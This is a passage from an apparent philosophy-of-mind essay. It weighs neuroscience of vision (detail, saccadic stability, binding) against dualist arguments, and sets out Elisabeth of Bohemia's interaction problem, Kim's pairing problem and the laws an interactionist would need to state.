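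Feldman could object that the visitor *sees* the Marilyns, which is different from being told that they are there. This is a good objection to Dennett, because a brain state with the content "more Marilyns" does not obviously account for how the wall looks. The isomorphism constraint also supports the objection. If her experience contains hundreds of distinct portraits, an explanation should identify something distinct in the brain for each. But this argument still depends on premise 1, because the constraint requires hundreds of sharp neural portraits only if her experience contains hundreds of sharp portraits.

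### Seeing more than one can report

The best-known evidence that experience is richer than people can report comes from an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People felt that they had seen all the letters but could name only four or five. On other trials, a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared told people which row to name. They could usually name about three of the four letters in that row. They did not know beforehand which row they would have to name, so about nine of the twelve letters must still have been available when the tone sounded. The advantage over trying to name all the letters disappeared when the tone came a second later.

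In 2007 Ned Block argued that people in such experiments consciously see all or nearly all the letters, each with its own shape, and that they can report only a few because the system that makes information available for report has a small capacity. If he is right, phenomenal consciousness includes more than access consciousness does. His critics answer that people may experience most of the letters only as letters of some sort until the tone directs their attention to a row. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues put false letters in the rows that people did not have to report, and people often believed they had seen real ones.

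Colour provided a further test in 2014, when Zohar Bronfman and colleagues found that people could judge whether the letters in the rows they were *not* reporting had varied or similar colours, without naming fewer letters. The researchers called this "cost-free" and took it to support Block. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* notes that nobody had tested how far out this ability extends, although the dispute about richness mainly concerns the edges of vision. Its three experiments provide evidence against cost-free judgements in peripheral vision. But it also warns that researchers often overstate how poor colour vision is at the edges, which is a point in favour of rich experience.

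Even if Block is right, his view does not help Feldman, who needs experience to contain more detail than the brain can hold. Block claims only that experience contains more than people can report, and he attributes the surplus to activity in the visual system. Sperling's tone could work only because the viewers' brains still held the letters.

### Illusion, and detail left in the world

Those who think we overestimate the detail in our visual experience often call the apparent detail a grand illusion. Feldman objects that people use "illusion" in two incompatible ways. Sometimes it means that a perception does not match the world, as when a straight stick in water looks bent. Here it means that the experience does not match the neural signals, even though the experience matches the world better than the signals do. A room really is full of detail, and a person who acted only on what the retina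 delivers at one moment would often make mistakes.

This is a reasonable complaint about the word. The viewer is right that the hedge has sharp leaves. Her mistake, if she has made one, is to think that all those leaves are in her experience now, when perhaps they are only in the garden. This view implies only that people can be wrong about how much detail their experience contains. Unlike Frankish's illusionism, it does not deny that experience has phenomenal character.

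Enactivists think that even this attributes too much error to the viewer. In 1992 Kevin O'Regan proposed that the brain uses the world as an "outside memory". Someone making a sandwich does not need a complete inner picture of the kitchen, because she can look at the jar when she needs it. Beatson and colleagues cite eye-movement recordings in which people doing such everyday tasks look almost entirely at the objects they are using and never look directly at most of the room. Noë holds that a scene seems detailed because we can see any of its details by glancing at it, and that ordinary people do not believe they have it all in mind at once. Others have compared the impression of detail to a child's belief that the refrigerator light is always on, because it is on whenever she opens the door.

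This reply removes the need for 18 million points, because the brain does not have to store the detail of the leaves if the viewer can look at the hedge to get it. But the fact that she could glance at the edge of the hedge does not settle how it looks to her before she does, and to explain that the theorist still needs something like Rosenholtz's statistics. Nor does the reply require the enactivists' stronger claim that the hedge is part of the experience. A physicalist can say that the experience depends only on the brain's sparse description of the scene and its record of where to look for more.

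### A test for theories of the brain

Feldman's arithmetic holds up against these objections, and is stronger than he presented it, but his contradiction fails. The contradiction requires experience to contain accurate fine detail across the whole scene, and the evidence suggests that experience is detailed at the centre and sparser, partly invented or less definite elsewhere. Levine's question of why any of this feels like something remains open.

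Feldman also proposes that the field adopt what he calls touchstone problems, everyday experiences with clear information-processing requirements. This proposal does not depend on the contradiction. Under it, anyone who puts forward a theory of the brain should show how, if true, the theory would help explain these experiences. His examples include the detailed scene, the broken grid, and how we see colour, shape and movement as belonging to one object. He says he has put this challenge informally to several leading proponents of alternative theories and has never heard "even a vague claim of adequacy". Some have suggested that the relevant processing happens inside cells. He replies that spikes are the only known way to send signals quickly over long distances in the brain, so these theories face the same limits.

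The detailed scene is a good test of a theory if we describe it carefully. A theory should explain why the room seems detailed, why most people fail to notice the loss of colour at the edges of vision, and why the barbs of the honeycomb still disappear there. Defenders of global workspace theory can say that the workspace holds a few objects and a summary of the rest. The test is harder for integrated information theory, which identifies the way space looks with the structure of grids of neurons. Those grids have far fewer cells for the edges of vision, so an empty sky should have a coarser structure there. Defenders of the theory would have to say that people cannot tell, which fits poorly with a theory that starts from what introspection finds in experience.

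The same test applies to interactionism. An interactionist might suggest that the mind supplies the detail for which the brain has no room. But the eyes do not collect that detail until they move, so the mind could only guess at it from what the brain already has. If the mind had another source, a person looking at Feldman's cross should be able to read the small letters on the left.

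## How scattered and shifting signals could yield one stable scene

People have thought the brain could not account for other features of seeing besides fine detail. The eyes jump three or four times a second, and each jump shifts the image of the room across the retina, but the room seems to stay still. Different parts of the visual cortex respond most strongly to colour, movement and shape, yet a person sees one red ball rolling past. Feldman thinks existing neuroscience cannot explain either effect.

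### The copy of the command

Anyone can make the world seem to jump by closing one eye and pressing gently on the outer corner of the other. A saccade moves the image on the retina much further, yet the world seems to stay still. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain uses its own command to the eye muscles to correct for the shift in the image. Neuroscientists now call the internal copy of this command a corollary discharge. A finger moves the eye without any such command, he reasoned, so the brain does not correct for the shift. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recount in *Perisaccadic and Attentional Remapping of Receptive Fields in Lateral Intraparietal Area* that Helmholtz also examined a patient with a paralysed eye muscle. When the patient tried to look in that muscle's direction, the brain sent the command, the eye stayed where it was, and the world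 seemed to move.

In 1992 Jean-René Duhamel, Carol Colby and Michael Goldberg found cells that seem to use such a copy in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the monkey parietal lobe. If a cell's receptive field lies 5 degrees to the left of the monkey's point of gaze, and the monkey is about to look 10 degrees to the right, the field will end up 5 degrees to the right of the present point of gaze. Many cells began to respond to a light at that future position before the eyes moved. According to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, LIP cells normally respond about 70 milliseconds after a light enters their field, but these responses started 80 milliseconds before the saccade. *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect* reports that 16 of 36 cells shifted early, and 22 of 23 kept a trace of a light that had flashed briefly at the future position.

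This shift, known as remapping, would let the brain predict which cells should respond to the rose after the next saccade and, if they do, conclude that the rose has not moved.

In 2014 Marc Zirnsak and colleagues cast doubt on the finding. They tested cells in the frontal eye field, which helps to direct gaze, each with a grid of positions. The receptive fields converged on the place where the monkey was about to look. This could reflect attention to the target, which would not help to keep track of where things are. Wang and colleagues then made monkeys wait before each saccade, which separated the target's appearance from the command to move. They recorded about 400 cells in each of the two areas. The fields first shifted towards the target, even while the monkeys were waiting, but around the time the eyes moved they shifted to the future position, by nearly the full length of the saccade.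 Zirnsak's team had summed responses over 300 milliseconds, which blends the two shifts.

Researchers have reported remapping in at least eight areas, from V1 to the frontal eye field (Xu, Denagamage and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-saccadic suppression and compensatory cortical distortions support predictive visual remapping*). However, *Perisaccadic Updating of Visual Representations and Attentional States* notes that cells in the monkey's main motion area do not shift forward in this way. Remapping is also imprecise. The centre of gaze takes up so much of the cortex that one saccade corresponds to different distances on different parts of the map. In Xu and colleagues' computer model, this unevenness produces errors, though two kinds of distortion partly cancel each other. In recordings from 377 cells in V2, the cells whose activity fell most before a saccade also shifted closest to the right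 direction.

Recordings show only that the shifts accompany saccades. *Saccadic Corollary Discharge Underlies Stable Visual Perception* describes a test of whether perception depends on the copied command. Researchers trained monkeys to report where their eyes were pointing, then blocked the command in the thalamus, on its way from the midbrain to the frontal cortex. With the signal blocked, the monkeys misjudged where their eyes were pointing. In *A role of the human thalamus in predicting the perceptual consequences*, Ostendorf, Liebermann and Ploner (2013) tested 14 people with small strokes in the thalamus, who had to judge which way a target jumped as their eyes moved. In six of them, these judgments differed clearly between leftward and rightward saccades.

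The evidence for precise remapping in people is weaker. *The Representation of Stimulus Features during Stable Fixation and Active Vision* describes an experiment that used a program to decode how fine a pattern was from brain activity. Just before a saccade, this information was available unusually early at the position where remapping would put it, but also everywhere else, which a precise shift of receptive fields would not produce.

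### Why nobody sees the smear

During a saccade, the image sweeps across the retina at up to several hundred degrees a second, but people do not notice it. One reason is that sensitivity to contrast starts to fall 50 to 100 milliseconds before the eyes move and recovers soon after they do. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss comes from the brain's copy of the command to move the eyes.

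Some of this stability may not depend on a command to move the eyes. Rolfs, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Lawful kinematics link eye movements to the limits of high-speed perception*, asked people to keep their eyes still while a small striped patch moved rapidly across a screen. Above a certain speed, people saw the patch vanish from one side and appear on the other, with no movement in between. That speed was about half the top speed of a saccade over the same distance, and it varied between people in line with their own saccades. The visual system may therefore be tuned to miss the kind of movement its own saccades produce, whether or not a saccade is under way.

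The sharp image that follows a saccade also helps to hide the smear. In *Comparing masking and habituation roles in saccadic omission of stimuli*, Calleri, Pomè and Zimmermann (2026) flashed a still striped pattern while people's eyes were moving. Participants reported seeing motion on 78 per cent of trials, but on only 22 per cent when another pattern appeared as their eyes landed. The second pattern made little difference when the first came into view gradually. But people got worse at detecting that gradual kind of movement after a hundred exposures to it, which suggests that the visual system learns to ignore what saccades regularly produce. Only nine people completed each experiment.

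The copied command probably does help keep the scene stable. Bucklaew, Coop and Mitchell (2026), in *Neural subpopulations in marmoset area MT/MTC detect and discount saccade-related retinal motion*, found motion cells in marmosets that responded strongly when a moving picture imitated a saccade but hardly at all during real saccades. Other cells responded most strongly to saccades in particular directions, even in complete darkness, when only a signal from inside the brain could have distinguished the directions.

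### Stillness as the default

The eyes rarely land exactly where the command sent them, so even a good prediction is usually slightly off. If the brain treated every small mismatch as movement, the room would seem to twitch with each saccade. Many researchers therefore think the brain assumes nothing has moved unless it has strong evidence otherwise.

The main evidence is that people are bad at noticing real movement during a saccade. They often miss a target's jump of a degree or so if it happens while their eyes are moving toward it. Heiner Deubel, Werner Schneider and Bruce Bridgeman found in 1996 that people do much better if the target disappears during the saccade and reappears in its new position a moment after the eyes land. So the brain had kept fairly precise information about the target's old position, and apparently ignored it as long as something was in roughly the right place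 when the eyes landed.

In *Saccadic Suppression of Displacement Does Not Reflect a Saccade-Specific Bias*, Born (2019) compared target jumps during saccades with jumps that occurred while people kept their eyes still and a pattern briefly covered the screen. People missed jumps about equally often in both conditions, and a blank interval helped in both. Born concluded that any assumption of stability is general and appears whenever vision is poor, and that people may simply be missing the flicker that normally draws attention to a jump.

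The assumption and the copied command can work together, but the combination sometimes fails. *Inability to pursue nonrigid motion produces instability of spatial perception* describes a moving vortex that seems to jump with every saccade, although it moves continuously. The background appears still, so the viewer's brain has allowed for the eye movement but not for how far the vortex travelled in the meantime.

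### Is the mosaic of glances too slow and too sparse?

Feldman argues that the brain could not piece together a full picture of the room from successive glances, because three or four glances a second are too slow (a film needs about 20 frames a second to look smooth) and give too few sharp patches to add up to a detailed view.

The comparison with film fails because each frame is a still picture, so all the movement has to come from changes between frames. During a glance, which lasts a quarter of a second or more, light keeps reaching the whole retina and cells keep responding to changes. A viewer can therefore see a cat move across the edge of the scene between two saccades. A saccade changes which part of the scene the eye samples finely, but it does not determine how often the brain receives information about the rest.

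The point about sparseness is correct, and a rough calculation strengthens it. Covering everything within 20 degrees of the centre with sharp patches one degree across would take about 1,600 glances and more than seven minutes. The brain does not seem to join the patches up either. In 1982 John Jonides, David Irwin and Steven Yantis showed people 12 dots before a saccade and 12 after it, which together filled a five-by-five grid except for one gap that people had to find. People did better than when their eyes had stayed still, which looked like evidence that two glances fuse into one picture. The following year the same researchers found that the advantage came from the screen, which had kept glowing faintly. Beatson and colleagues conclude from this and later work that people combine little detail across saccades.

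This defeats the mosaic theory, but Feldman gets a contradiction from it only by again assuming that experience contains a sharp picture of the whole room. He also argues that no brain could carry all the information in one glance over to the next, but remapping need not do so. Patrick Cavanagh and colleagues proposed in 2010 that the brain carries over only pointers to the few things a person is attending to, and single-cell experiments on remapping typically use one small light at a time.

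A room can also look still without a still picture of it inside the head. The brain has to register that things are where they were, and it can do this while the activity in V1 changes completely with every glance. These answers show that stability is consistent with what neuroscientists know about neurons. They don't fully explain it, because nobody has shown how a few pointers, a coarse summary and an assumption of stillness produce the impression of a whole room that was there all along.

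### Which features belong together

Suppose a red ball rolls to the left while a blue box slides to the right. Some cells respond to red and others to blue, some to leftward movement and others to rightward movement, some to a ball and others to a box. A blue ball and a red box could produce the same set of signals. The functional side of the *binding problem* is how the brain keeps track of which features go together.

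People sometimes register colours and shapes correctly but combine them wrongly, a mistake psychologists call an illusory conjunction. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) describes a classic experiment by Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt in which people glimpsed a row of coloured letters between two digits. They had to report the digits first, which kept them from concentrating on the letters. Someone shown a blue T and a brown R might then report a brown T.

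Treisman thought that features such as colour and shape remain separate until a person attends to a place, and that attention then joins the features there. Striking support came from R.M., a patient with damage to the parietal and occipital lobes on both sides of his brain. He was aware of only one object at a time, and he often reported it with a feature that belonged to another. According to *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, when shown a yellow square and a blue triangle, he might report a yellow triangle. He could recognise colours and shapes fairly well but could not say where things were, even while staring at them. He had relatively little trouble searching for an object with one distinctive feature but great difficulty searching for a combination of two.

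*Seeing without a Scene* reports that a woman with similar difficulties looked at an opaque yellow water jug and said it resembled a "pitcher of lemonade". She had identified the jug and the colour, but had not seen that the yellow belonged to the plastic.

Location cannot fully explain how the brain binds features, because people can attend to one of two overlapping objects. Roelfsema proposes that the brain binds features by making the cells that respond to them fire faster, in every area at once. When a monkey mentally traces one of two tangled curves, V1 cells along that curve fire faster, first near its start and then further along. To test whether this late increase matters, researchers switched off V1 in mice just after the first wave of signals had passed. The mice could still detect stripes on a plain grey background but could no longer pick out a figure from a textured background.

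On this account, the brain can bind only one new combination at a time. People do trace curves one by one, and they take longer to judge whether two points lie on the same object when the points are further apart.

An older proposal, which Noë and Thompson doubted, is that synchrony binds the signals from one object together. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* describes experiments from the 1980s in which cells up to 7 millimetres apart in the visual cortex of kittens synchronised their spikes when a single contour drove them. Such synchrony would allow the brain to label several objects at once, each with its own rhythm. But Roelfsema points out that these fast rhythms usually die out over a few millimetres, while cells for the two ends of one object can lie centimetres apart in human V1. In the curve-tracing task, cells responding to the same curve were no more synchronised than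 cells responding to different curves, and in one of three monkeys they were not synchronised at all.

Some researchers still defend synchrony. *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* (2026) predicts how well people can see a rectangle in a textured pattern from the fact that rhythms synchronise most easily when their frequencies are similar and the cells are close together. The experiment measured people's judgements, so a mechanism that favours similar and neighbouring elements for some other reason might give the same result.

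The simplest solution would be to have cells that respond to combinations of features, such as one that fires only for red vertical lines. The visual cortex contains many of these, and they probably account for much of ordinary seeing. But there cannot be one for every combination. Twenty colours, twenty directions of movement, twenty tilts and a thousand shapes give eight million combinations, and having one cell for each at a thousand places would require about half the neurons in the human cortex.

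Some researchers have argued that there is no real binding problem in vision, because so many cells respond to combinations of features. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* (2026) replies that people can steadily see the wrong pairings of colour and movement. In a display that Daw-An Wu, Ryota Kanai and Shinsuke Shimojo published in 2004, red dots move up and green dots move down in the middle, and the reverse happens at the edges. People looking at the middle tend to see red dots moving up everywhere. *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features* treats this as active binding of the features at the edges, rather than a mere failure to combine them.

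The current evidence best fits a division of labour in which cells tuned to combinations handle familiar pairings, and attention, working through faster firing, handles new ones. Feldman objects that no single place in the brain could hold the combined result. If Roelfsema is right, no such place is needed, because the faster firing marks the ball's colour, shape and movement wherever in the brain each is represented. In an earlier paper, which *A Concept-Value Network as a Brain Model* appears to quote, Feldman described matching features to objects as not normally a problem "in the sense of being mysterious", but he does find it mysterious why the result is a single experience.

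### Does one experience need an indivisible subject?

The person who sees the ball experiences its redness, roundness and movement together. Explaining this unity is a different problem from the functional one, since R.M. saw his yellow triangle as a single thing even though its colour was wrong.

Descartes argued in his *Meditations* (1641) that a body always has parts, while he could find no parts in himself as a thinking thing. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a person could walk around in it as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception, so Leibniz looked for perception in something simple, meaning something without parts. The reasoning they inspired goes roughly like this:

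1. When someone sees the ball, one subject is aware of its colour, shape and movement together.
2. If that subject had parts, either each part would be aware of only some of these features, or one part would be aware of them all.
3. If each part were aware of only some, nothing would be aware of them together.
4. If one part were aware of them all, that part would be the real subject, and the same question would arise about its own parts.
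5. So the subject has no parts, and it cannot be a brain.

Immanuel Kant, who called this argument the Achilles of its kind, illustrated premise 3 in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). If several beings each think one word of a verse, none of them thinks the whole verse. But he denied that the argument proves anything about what the subject is made of. A whole can do something that none of its parts does, as when a body's movement consists of the combined movements of its parts. Premise 2 overlooks this possibility. Kant added that the "I" in "I think" seems simple only because it gives no information about the thing it refers to.

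Dualists can reply that we understand how moving parts make a moving body, whereas nobody understands how many neurons make one subject. That is true, but it restates the explanatory gap, and the argument was supposed to prove something stronger. Its defenders must also allow that an indivisible mind can have a complex experience, because the scene contains a ball, a box and a floor. Leibniz accepted this and described perception as the representation of many things in one. It is then no longer obvious why something with many parts could not have a unified experience.

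Physicalists still have to say which groups of neurons make up a single subject. Under integrated information theory, it is the system with the greatest phi, and under global workspace theory, it is the neurons that make information available to many processes at once. Neither answer follows from the physics of neurons alone.

### When surgeons divide the brain

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the cortex. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues flashed words to the left of where such patients were looking. The signals went to the right half of the brain, but in most people the left half controls speech. A patient would say she had seen nothing, then feel among several hidden objects with her left hand, which the right half controls, and pick out the one the word named.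 Sperry concluded that each half had its own stream of consciousness.

Split-brain patients generally behave like one person outside the laboratory, partly because moving the eyes gives both halves of the brain much the same view. In 1971 Thomas Nagel argued that there may be no definite number of minds in such a patient. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could indicate where an object had appeared on either side, in speech or with either hand, but could not tell whether objects on the two sides matched. They took this as evidence of one conscious subject whose perceptions are not combined. Critics answered that one half of the brain can pick up clues from what the other half makes the body do, and that some fibres connecting the halves lower in the brain survive the operation.

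Those lower routes can do more than one might expect. Colby, Berman and colleagues (2005), in *Corollary discharge and spatial updating*, studied whether space remains unified in monkeys whose connections between the halves of the cortex had been cut. The animals at first had trouble keeping track of a light's remembered position when a saccade moved it from one half's side of the scene to the other's, but they eventually learned to do so.

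Neither interpretation of the patients fits the argument from unity well. If there are two subjects after the operation, a surgeon has turned one subject into two by cutting fibres, which is easy to understand if subjects have parts and hard if they do not. A dualist could say that a second mind came into existence, or, as the neurophysiologist John Eccles held, that the conscious self is linked to the half of the brain that controls speech. If there is still one subject, then being one subject is not enough to bring its perceptions together, and the fibres are needed too.

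### What a simple mind would still need

Even if the subject is a simple mind distinct from the brain, signals about red, roundness and leftward movement arise in different brain areas, and the mind has to receive them in the right combinations. If the brain has already sorted them, it has solved the functional problem, and the mind's simplicity played no part in the solution. If they arrive unsorted, the mind needs some way to tell that the red belongs to the ball and not the box. R.M.'s mind, if he had one of this kind, was as simple as anyone's, yet it could not do this without an intact parietal cortex.

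Descartes saw part of the difficulty, since he thought that the images from the two eyes must unite somewhere before they reach the soul. He chose the pineal gland as the meeting point because most other parts of the brain come in pairs. In his account, then, the body joins the images. Modern anatomists have found no single place where colour, shape and movement all meet, so an interactionist cannot say that the mind reads off the finished scene at one spot in the brain.

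Her psychophysical law would instead have to link one experience to activity spread over many areas and include whatever marks that activity as belonging together, such as the faster firing that Roelfsema describes. The law would also have to cover mistakes. When R.M. was shown a yellow square and a blue triangle, his brain was in a state that went with seeing a yellow triangle, and a simple mind would have had to see one too.

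## What an account of interaction has to state

Even a simple mind would need some way to affect its brain. In May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how it could do so.

### Elisabeth's question

Elisabeth wanted to know how a soul that only thinks could move the "spirits", the fine fluid that people then believed flowed through the nerves and worked the muscles. She reasoned that a thing moves because something pushes it, and that how it moves depends on the push and on the pusher's shape and surface. A push requires contact, and anything with a surface takes up space. Descartes had denied that the soul takes up any space, so she could not see how it could touch anything. She asked him for a definition of the soul that went beyond its thinking.

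His answers appear in *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017). He admitted that he had written almost nothing about how soul and body are united. He thought we have one basic notion for the body, another for the soul and a third for their union. We go wrong, he thought, when we use one to explain another, as when we picture the soul moving the body the way one body moves another. He compared the soul to weight, which people used to think of as something distinct from a rock that carried the rock towards the centre of the earth, without imagining that it pressed on the rock with a surface of its own. Descartes rejected this theory of weight, and suggested that people found it easy to grasp only because they already had the idea of a soul moving a body and had misapplied it to rocks.

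Elisabeth did not see why she should accept an idea about souls that was false of rocks. In the translation that Janssen-Lauret quotes in *Elisabeth of Bohemia as a Naturalistic Dualist*, she says it would be easier "to concede matter and extension to the soul" than to accept that an immaterial thing could move a body. She also asked why a soul that can exist without the body should lose its power to reason because of a bodily vapour.

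Descartes replied to Elisabeth that we understand the union best through the senses and everyday life, when we are not philosophising. He doubted that anyone could think of soul and body as two distinct things and, at the same time, as one united thing. He told her she was free to think of the soul as extended. In July she answered that her senses showed that the soul moves the body, but not how. No reply from Descartes survives.

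Some historians read Elisabeth as a materialist. Janssen-Lauret argues that she accepted dualism and was pressing Descartes for the kind of causal explanation that the new physics gave for bodies. If so, dualists should want that kind of explanation too.

### Hume's reply

Elisabeth assumed that causes work by contact, and Closer to Truth's *Interactive Dualism* notes that this assumption belongs to physics before Newton. David Hume gave a more general answer in *Of the immateriality of the soul*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He imagined a lever with a one-pound weight at each end. We learn only from experience that the weights' movement depends on their distance from the pivot, and Hume thought the same was true of every cause. As far as we can tell in advance, "any thing may produce any thing". So the fact that thought and motion seem to have nothing in common is no evidence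 against a causal link between them.

Hume argued that matter can cause thought, and said this conclusion favoured the materialists. Interactionists can also use his principle that "any thing may produce any thing", since it covers experiences. Hume discussed the will in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion* (1748). We can move our fingers at will but not our liver, and we know this only from experience. Someone whose arm has just become paralysed tries to move it and feels as much in command of it as ever. Hume added that, according to anatomists, the will acts on the arm only indirectly, through nerves and animal spirits or something smaller still. A person therefore wills one event and immediately produces a different one that she knows nothing about.

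This answers the objection that an unextended soul could not push anything. But if we learn about causes only by finding which events regularly go together, the interactionist has to say which events those are. Deciding to raise an arm regularly goes with the arm's rising, but some brain activity regularly goes with both, so the regularity does not show whether the decision or the brain activity moves the arm.

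A dualist needs laws of mind–brain interaction, but can do without an intuitive picture of how mind and brain make contact. Newton could not explain how the sun pulls on a planet across empty space, and Leibniz complained about it. Physicists came to accept Newton's theory of gravity anyway, because it identifies the property that matters (mass) and gives the strength of the pull at any distance.

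### Eight things to state

Interactionists need laws that run in both directions. Let B be the state of a brain and E the state of the mind, or the experience, that goes with it. In outline, and leaving aside influences from outside the body, the laws would have this form:

dB/dt = N(B) + h(B, E)

dE/dt = g(B, E)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the brain and the experience change. N is the change that ordinary physics predicts for the brain alone, h is whatever the experience adds to that change, and g determines how the experience changes. Nobody has written down h or g. Epiphenomenalists hold that h is zero. A property dualist may prefer to replace the second equation with E = f(B), so that the brain's present state fixes the experience.

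To fill in these laws and check them, an interactionist would have to state eight things:

1. What interacts. B and E have no definite meaning until we know whether E is a state of a separate mind or a property of the brain, and which parts of the brain are involved.
2. Which brain property yields which experience. Otherwise the account does not explain why a rose looks red and not green.
3. Which physical quantity an experience changes, where, when and by how much. An experience can move the tongue only by changing something in the nervous system.
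4. How the mental side evolves between contacts with the brain. If a mind can deliberate or remember by itself, its next effect depends on what has happened in it since the last one.
5. What ties this mind to this brain. Without such a tie, one person's decision could as easily move another person's hand.
6. What happens to energy and momentum. Physicists keep strict accounts of both, and anything that moves matter normally shows up in them.
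7. Why damage and stimulation have the effects they do. Elisabeth's question about vapours was an early version of this one.
8. What we would observe that a purely neural account does not predict. If there is nothing, the extra laws do no work.

### Saying that a rose is red

Suppose a woman glances at a rose and says "red" a little over half a second later. On the purely neural account, activity spreads from her cones to her colour-selective cortex, and further activity produces the word and the commands to her lips and tongue. The experience of red plays no separate part. An interactionist thinks it does play a separate part, and so has to say where it fits in this sequence.

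A substance dualist would say that the brain interacts with the mind, and a property dualist that one property of the brain interacts with others. Both then need a law that connects the look of red to some feature of brain activity. That feature must be specific enough to exclude activity that occurs without a corresponding experience, such as the signals Hesse and Tsao recorded for a face that the monkey presumably did not see.

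For the experience to influence her answer, it has to act after the colour response begins and before the commands leave for her speech muscles, which allows a few hundred milliseconds. The interactionist could propose that it changes the membrane voltage of certain cells. A resting cell typically fires when this voltage rises by about 15 millivolts, so the account should state how much of the rise comes from the experience. Changing the voltage requires moving ions, so the account must also say where the energy to move them comes from. If the woman hesitates between "red" and "crimson", the interactionist has to say whether she weighs the words in her mind or her brain. If someone else is looking at the same rose, the account must explain why the woman's experience acts on her own speech muscles and not on the other person's.

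The account also has to fit the evidence from patients. Jonathan I., who lost his colour vision in an accident, would presumably have called the rose grey while knowing that roses are red. TN is harder to explain, because he picked up the red block while insisting that he could see no blocks. If colour can guide a hand without being experienced, the interactionist must explain what the experience adds in people who have it. This difficulty is smaller if Phillips is right that blindsight involves faint experience.

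Finally, if the experience makes a difference, some cells between the woman's colour cortex and her tongue should fire in a way that their inputs and chemistry do not predict. Finding such firing would not settle the matter, because if the brain's state fixes the experience, so that E = f(B), then h depends only on the brain. A physicist could then describe the firing as a new physical effect without mentioning experience. The interactionist's prediction would be more distinctive if the mind were partly independent of the brain, because two brains in exactly the same state might then behave differently.

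### Why this mind moves this body

Elisabeth asked how a soul could move any body. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, developing an idea that John Foster published in 1968, asked why a soul that can move bodies should move one particular body rather than another. Spackman (2013) treats this "pairing problem" as a separate objection to dualism.

In Kim's example, two guns go off at the same moment and kill two people. We can work out which shot killed which person by following the bullets, or from the distance and direction between each gun and each victim. Suppose instead that two souls in exactly the same state both decide to raise a left arm, and two left arms go up. If souls are not in space, neither soul is nearer to one arm than to the other. Saying that each soul moves the arm of its own body is circular, as Biola University's *Why does my soul act on my particular body* explains, since a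 body counts as that soul's body only because of the causal connection between them.

Shiller, in *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If two things differ in what they have the power to affect, they also differ in some other way, either in themselves or in how they are related to the things they affect.
2. If interactionism is true, two minds that are exactly alike can control two different brains that are exactly alike.
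3. Minds outside space have no relation to their brains that could account for this.
4. So interactionism is false.

Premise 2 involves an imagined perfect duplicate of a person somewhere else in the universe. Shiller is unsure whether premise 1 is necessarily true, and he prefers a weaker version, on which every unexplained difference in power makes a theory less plausible. Even this version is a serious problem for interactionists, who have billions of minds to match with brains.

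One reply is that minds do have locations. The arguments about Mary and zombies don't require experience to be outside space. Kim asked what would stop a mind with a location from being a material thing, and what would happen if two minds occupied one brain. Shiller regards these as difficult questions rather than an argument. Property dualists hardly need the reply, since on their view the experience of red belongs to the brain it affects.

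Another reply is that each mind has an individual power to affect one particular brain. Shiller objects that if this power has no explanation, there is no reason why a mind should not control one brain today and a different one tomorrow. He thinks a better version is what he calls the kindling hypothesis, in which a brain produces a mind whose properties happen to suit that brain, so the mind can affect no other. This works for ordinary people because their brains all differ, but a duplicate brain would presumably produce a duplicate mind, and each mind would then suit both brains.

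A substance dualist can also include the pairing of minds and bodies in the law itself. Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, describes a law of this form, on which mind y has a certain experience if body x has a certain physical property and x is tethered to y. Kim dismissed a similar idea, Descartes's "union", because the word "merely gives a name to the mystery". Shiller is more tolerant, since scientists often posit things that they do not yet understand. A law might be that a mind begins to exist when a brain reaches a certain stage of development and stays tethered to that brain until it dies. Such a law would answer Kim's objection, though it would need a clause for split-brain patients.

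The pairing argument does not refute interactionism, but it does mean that substance dualism, unlike property dualism, needs an extra assumption to explain which mind is paired with which body.

### Choosing among neurons

Shiller thinks the same problem also arises inside the brain, where it is harder because a mind must affect some neurons and not others. The cells in the motor cortex that control the feet do not differ systematically from those that control the hands, except in what they connect to. To make the woman say "red" and not "green", her mind would have to excite a scattered group of cells among billions of similar ones, and then a different group a moment later.

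Each of the replies to Kim becomes less plausible here. If a mind affects the cells it overlaps, it must keep changing into very complicated shapes, and those shapes, rather than the look of red, would explain its effects on the cells. If minds are tethered to cells, there must be a great many tethers, and something must have attached them to the right cells as the brain developed. A brain might produce one mind that suits it as a whole, but it is much harder to see how tens of thousands of mental states could each come to suit a different group of cells.

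An interactionist could answer that the brain's wiring does most of the selecting. Cells that respond to red already excite the cells that lead to the word "red", and the experience might only need to release the prepared word. Shiller accepts that the brain works out many details of an action unconsciously, such as how to grip a teacup, but he thinks the mind would still have to give the brain something as complex as a representation of the goal. Releasing a prepared word requires a much simpler input. But on this account the neurons determine the word, and the experience affects only whether the woman speaks. Most interactionists want to say that she answers "red" *because* of how the rose looks to her.

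### The physical side of the law

The second item on the list is a law by which brain activity gives rise to experience. Chalmers and other property dualists need such a law as much as interactionists do. Schaffer calls the physical property in the law its physical correlate, or P, and argues that no property can be P if the law is basic.

He argues that P would have to meet two conflicting requirements. First, it must be simple enough for a basic law. Physicists state their basic laws in terms of properties such as mass and charge, and would not take seriously a basic law about telephones or livers. Schaffer's example is quantum mechanics, in which John von Neumann gave measurement a special role. Many physicists rejected this partly because measurement is too complicated for a basic law. They would object just as much to a law that gave that role to "the activation of the primary visual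 cortex".

P must also accompany human experience, because that is what the law is supposed to explain. A law that gave every electron a tiny amount of experience because of its charge would be simple, but it would not explain why a person sees red. The physical states that accompany human experience are states of neurons, which are far too complicated to meet the first requirement. In 1959 J. J. C. Smart made a similar objection, writing that basic laws about billions of neurons would be "like nothing so far known in science".

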